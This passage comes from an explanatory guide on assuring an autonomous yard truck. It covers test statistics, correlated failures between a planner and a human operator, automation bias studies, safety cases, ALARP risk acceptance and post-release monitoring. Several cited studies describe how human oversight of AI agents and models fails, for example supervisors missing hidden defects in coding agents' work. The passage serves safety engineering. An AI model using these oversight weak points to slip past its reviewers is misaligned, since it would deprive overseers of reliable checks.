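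Stop tests can show more, because a failed stop is dangerous only when somebody needs the truck to stop. The rate of dangerous failures is the number of emergencies per hour multiplied by the probability that a stop fails in each. With one emergency every 100 hours, the truck can fail to stop in at most 1 of 100,000 emergencies, and showing this takes 300,000 tests. If gates and separate footpaths reduce emergencies to one every 10,000 hours, 3,000 tests are enough, but the team also needs evidence that emergencies are that rare.

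All these figures assume that the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will work. Three thousand stops on dry tarmac are almost no evidence about stopping on ice. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they really occur. This helps find weaknesses, but the team must correct for it when calculating a failure rate. If half the people in a test are crouching, a detector that often misses crouching people will have a far higher failure rate in the test than in a yard where few people crouch.

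Measuring test results can reveal more than recording only whether each test passed. If 30 stops from 15 km/h average 3.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the average is six standard deviations below a limit of 4 metres. If the same tests were recorded only as passes, they would show just that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. But good braking distances are not evidence against other kinds of failure, such as a command that never arrives.

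### Simulation, analysis and independent layers

A simulator could run 300,000 emergency stops overnight, but a single error in it could affect every one. If its programmers left out the 0.2 seconds that the truck's brakes take to act, every simulated stop from 8 metres per second would be 1.6 metres too short. TR 5469 therefore asks developers to validate the simulator itself by checking that it suits the purpose, that it can reveal faults, that its program is correct and that its results match real measurements. The obvious way to check the match is to run some of the same scenarios in both the yard and the simulator.

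Analysis can cover cases that nobody tests. For instance, engineers can check every path through the brake controller's program. According to the National Academies, such formal methods do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing for those networks. They can at least test whether a model has learned the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. The yard team could change the background and clothing in its pictures to see whether the detector recognises people or only their orange vests.

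Before release, engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar objects only on examples they have thought of. They have to assume, without being able to test it, that these examples represent what the truck will meet later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can list all the sequences of actions open to a flexible AI agent, so someone has to supervise it while it works.

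Independent layers make strict targets look much easier to reach. If 3,000 tests show that the planner misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, and 300 tests show that the operator misses fewer than 1 in 100, multiplying gives 1 in 100,000. The team has done 3,300 tests instead of 300,000. But the correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(planner misses) × P(operator misses, given that the planner has missed).

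The operator's 300 tests are valid only if they use the kind of situation the planner misses. Tests with clearly visible people would give an inaccurate result.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show how large this error can be. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and combined three people's answers for each item. The combined answers were wrong on 37.5 per cent of items, and the AI model Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13 per cent of items, but both were wrong on 22 per cent.

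When people saw several candidate answers from the AI before deciding, the figure rose to about 28 per cent. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the items Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Although the comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the fall, it suggests that a team should measure a human layer with the AI's advice on the screen if people will work that way.

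A person was a better second layer than another model, because errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60).

### Whether people catch the errors

Some of the most encouraging results come from a simulated intensive-care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 physicians to prescribe two drugs for patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. Of 228 recommendations, 76 were for dangerously high or low doses. The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of these if the system were about to give the doses automatically. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92 per cent.

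These figures are probably close to the best achievable, because the physicians had no time pressure and the researchers chose extreme doses. The physicians also said they would stop 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. Some of that may have been reasonable, because doctors disagree about the right dose. But in a hospital where 1 recommendation in 100 was unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would block about 35 safe doses for each dangerous one they blocked, and they might not stay so vigilant for long.

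Reviewers do worse when errors are harder to see. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical physicists would catch mistakes in automatically generated radiotherapy plans in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*. The mistakes were wrong entries by a user, which the automated system followed. Five physicists each reviewed 20 plans for prostate cancer, five of which had a wrong prescription, a wrong safety margin around the treatment target, or both.

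By the study's count, the physicists caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms about correct ones. Two never commented on margins, so they missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to most of the correct plans. One accepted only 13 per cent of the correct margins. Neither adding the words "non-standard margin" to the label nor drawing a reference outline helped.

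Reviewers have to measure a margin by hand because it is a thin three-dimensional layer, whereas a prescription appears as a number on the screen. They therefore missed the error largely because it was hard to see. Court and colleagues propose default margins for each hospital and an alert when a user changes them, and they rank warnings in the user guide last. The study was small and came from one institution, but it is enough to reject the assumption that expert review will reliably catch this error.

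Training does not solve the problem of automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's answers contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group. About 70 per cent of participants looked at the AI's answers, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

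Better displays may help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians. Half of them saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models produced the ratings, so this safeguard may fail when all the models make the same mistake.

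People who oversee coding agents can be busy and confident but still miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised such agents. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A company therefore cannot tell how well its reviewers find defects by counting completed reviews or asking reviewers how sure they are.

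The yard team should plant errors as subtle as the real ones, keep the workload normal, and count false alarms as well as misses. It should also avoid telling operators what to look for. In Court and colleagues' study, one physicist who had ignored margins began to question them after the subject came up.

### Building the safety case

A safety case connects these results to the hazards. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the yard truck, one part of the case might argue that a stopped truck stays still while anyone is in the gap between truck and trailer. It would depend on these claims:

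- The brake controller never releases without 10 seconds of "clear" reports. The evidence is an analysis of its program and a test with frozen reports.
- The detector wrongly reports the gap clear in at most 18 out of 1,000 cases. The evidence is 170 varied trials without a failure.
- Workers pull out the key that locks the brakes at least 19 times out of 20, including on dark, wet nights. The evidence is a count of what they do in the yard.
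- Nobody enters the gap for a reason the analysis has missed. The evidence is a review of near misses and conversations with the people who work there.

Every test could succeed and the argument that control works could still fail if some of the evidence was gathered under too narrow a range of conditions. The connections between claims therefore need as much scrutiny as the claims themselves.

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass and tend to look for evidence in its favour. A separate team can counter this by writing down what would disprove each claim and then looking for it. Publishing the case, as SMIRK's developers did, also helps because outsiders can find inconsistencies.

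### Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

No amount of testing brings the risk to zero, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes two established approaches. "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rules out intolerable risks, accepts very small ones, and requires developers to reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. "Globally at least equivalent" allows one risk to increase if others decrease by at least as much. Under this approach, a replacement system must be at least as safe overall as the old one.

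Suppose that trucks with human drivers injured one person in the yard every five years, and the team expects driverless trucks to injure one every ten. Even with this improvement, ALARP requires the team to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. A gate that costs €20,000, lasts ten years and halves the remaining risk would prevent half an injury on average over its lifetime, at a cost of €40,000 per injury prevented. If some of those injuries could be fatal, the company would find it hard to call that cost unreasonable.

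ALARP can also be more lenient than the comparison, which would rule out driverless trucks that injured someone every three years. ALARP might allow them if every practicable improvement had already been made.

The comparison needs a reliable figure for the old system, but one injury in five years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 200 years to about one a year. The comparison can also hide who bears the risk. Driverless trucks remove the danger to drivers, so the total risk could fall even if the workers who disconnect the hoses were in more danger than before. It seems better to treat the comparison as a minimum, set a separate limit for the people most exposed, and then apply ALARP.

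Small risks also add up. Ten hazards that each injure someone once in 50 years together injure someone every five years. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced AI models mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total risk implicit. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall.

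The same developers often leave out a safety margin for uncertainty, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one. For the yard truck, the team could add a simple margin by using the upper bound on the failure rate from the tests instead of the observed rate. After 3,000 stops without a failure, it would use 1 in 1,000 in its calculation rather than zero.

Whoever accepts the risk should sign a record of the reasons and the assumptions behind them. If a measure changes the design, the team has to assess the risk again before release, because the measure may have created a new hazard. If the risk is still unacceptable, the choices are further measures, a halt or a recall.

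### What to monitor after release

Once the trucks are in service, the team can check the assumptions it could only estimate before.

| What to record | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention delay | More than 1 response in 100 takes over 7 seconds | Lower the speed limit and recalculate the stopping distances |
| Operator workload | Requests wait in a queue, or the number of trucks per operator rises | Repeat the overload test |
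| Overrides | Operators agree with the AI more often and spend less time deciding | Plant errors and count how many they catch |
| Exceptions | Staff bypass a sensor or use the docking exception elsewhere | Find out why, and reopen the hazard analysis if it has become normal practice |
| Model changes | Retraining, a new sensor or a different speed | Repeat every test that depends on the old version |

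The team needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. If its estimate is right, about five responses in 500 planted events should be slower than 7 seconds. Twelve or more would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such series, so the team should treat a count that high as a sign that the estimate was wrong.

A falling number of overrides could mean that the AI has improved or that operators have stopped checking it. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists on outlining organs and tumours in scans, suggests tracking how closely the AI's outlines match the doctors' final versions and how long doctors spend correcting them. If agreement rises and correction time falls while the AI stays the same, the doctors may be relying on it too much. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result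 and the final decision. An auditor can then count how often the AI led clinicians to change a right decision to a wrong one, which a log of overrides alone would not show.

Reviewers' workload can rise even if the AI system's accuracy does not fall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work but 29.6 per cent of the second's. A company that replaced the second system with the first would need about a third more reviewing time. Exceptions deserve similar attention because each may be reasonable on its own while together they weaken every safeguard, as in the drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

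If the detector misses a dummy about as often as the team predicted, the team only needs to record the miss. It should reopen the hazard analysis if a near miss involves a person, command or situation missing from the control structure, if an assumption in the safety case turns out to be false, or if two layers it treated as independent fail together. For example, if glare hides a worker from both the planner and the operator, the calculated risk of 1 in 100,000 no longer has any basis, even if the worker jumps clear. The trucks should then run more slowly, or not at all in low sun, until the team has a new figure.
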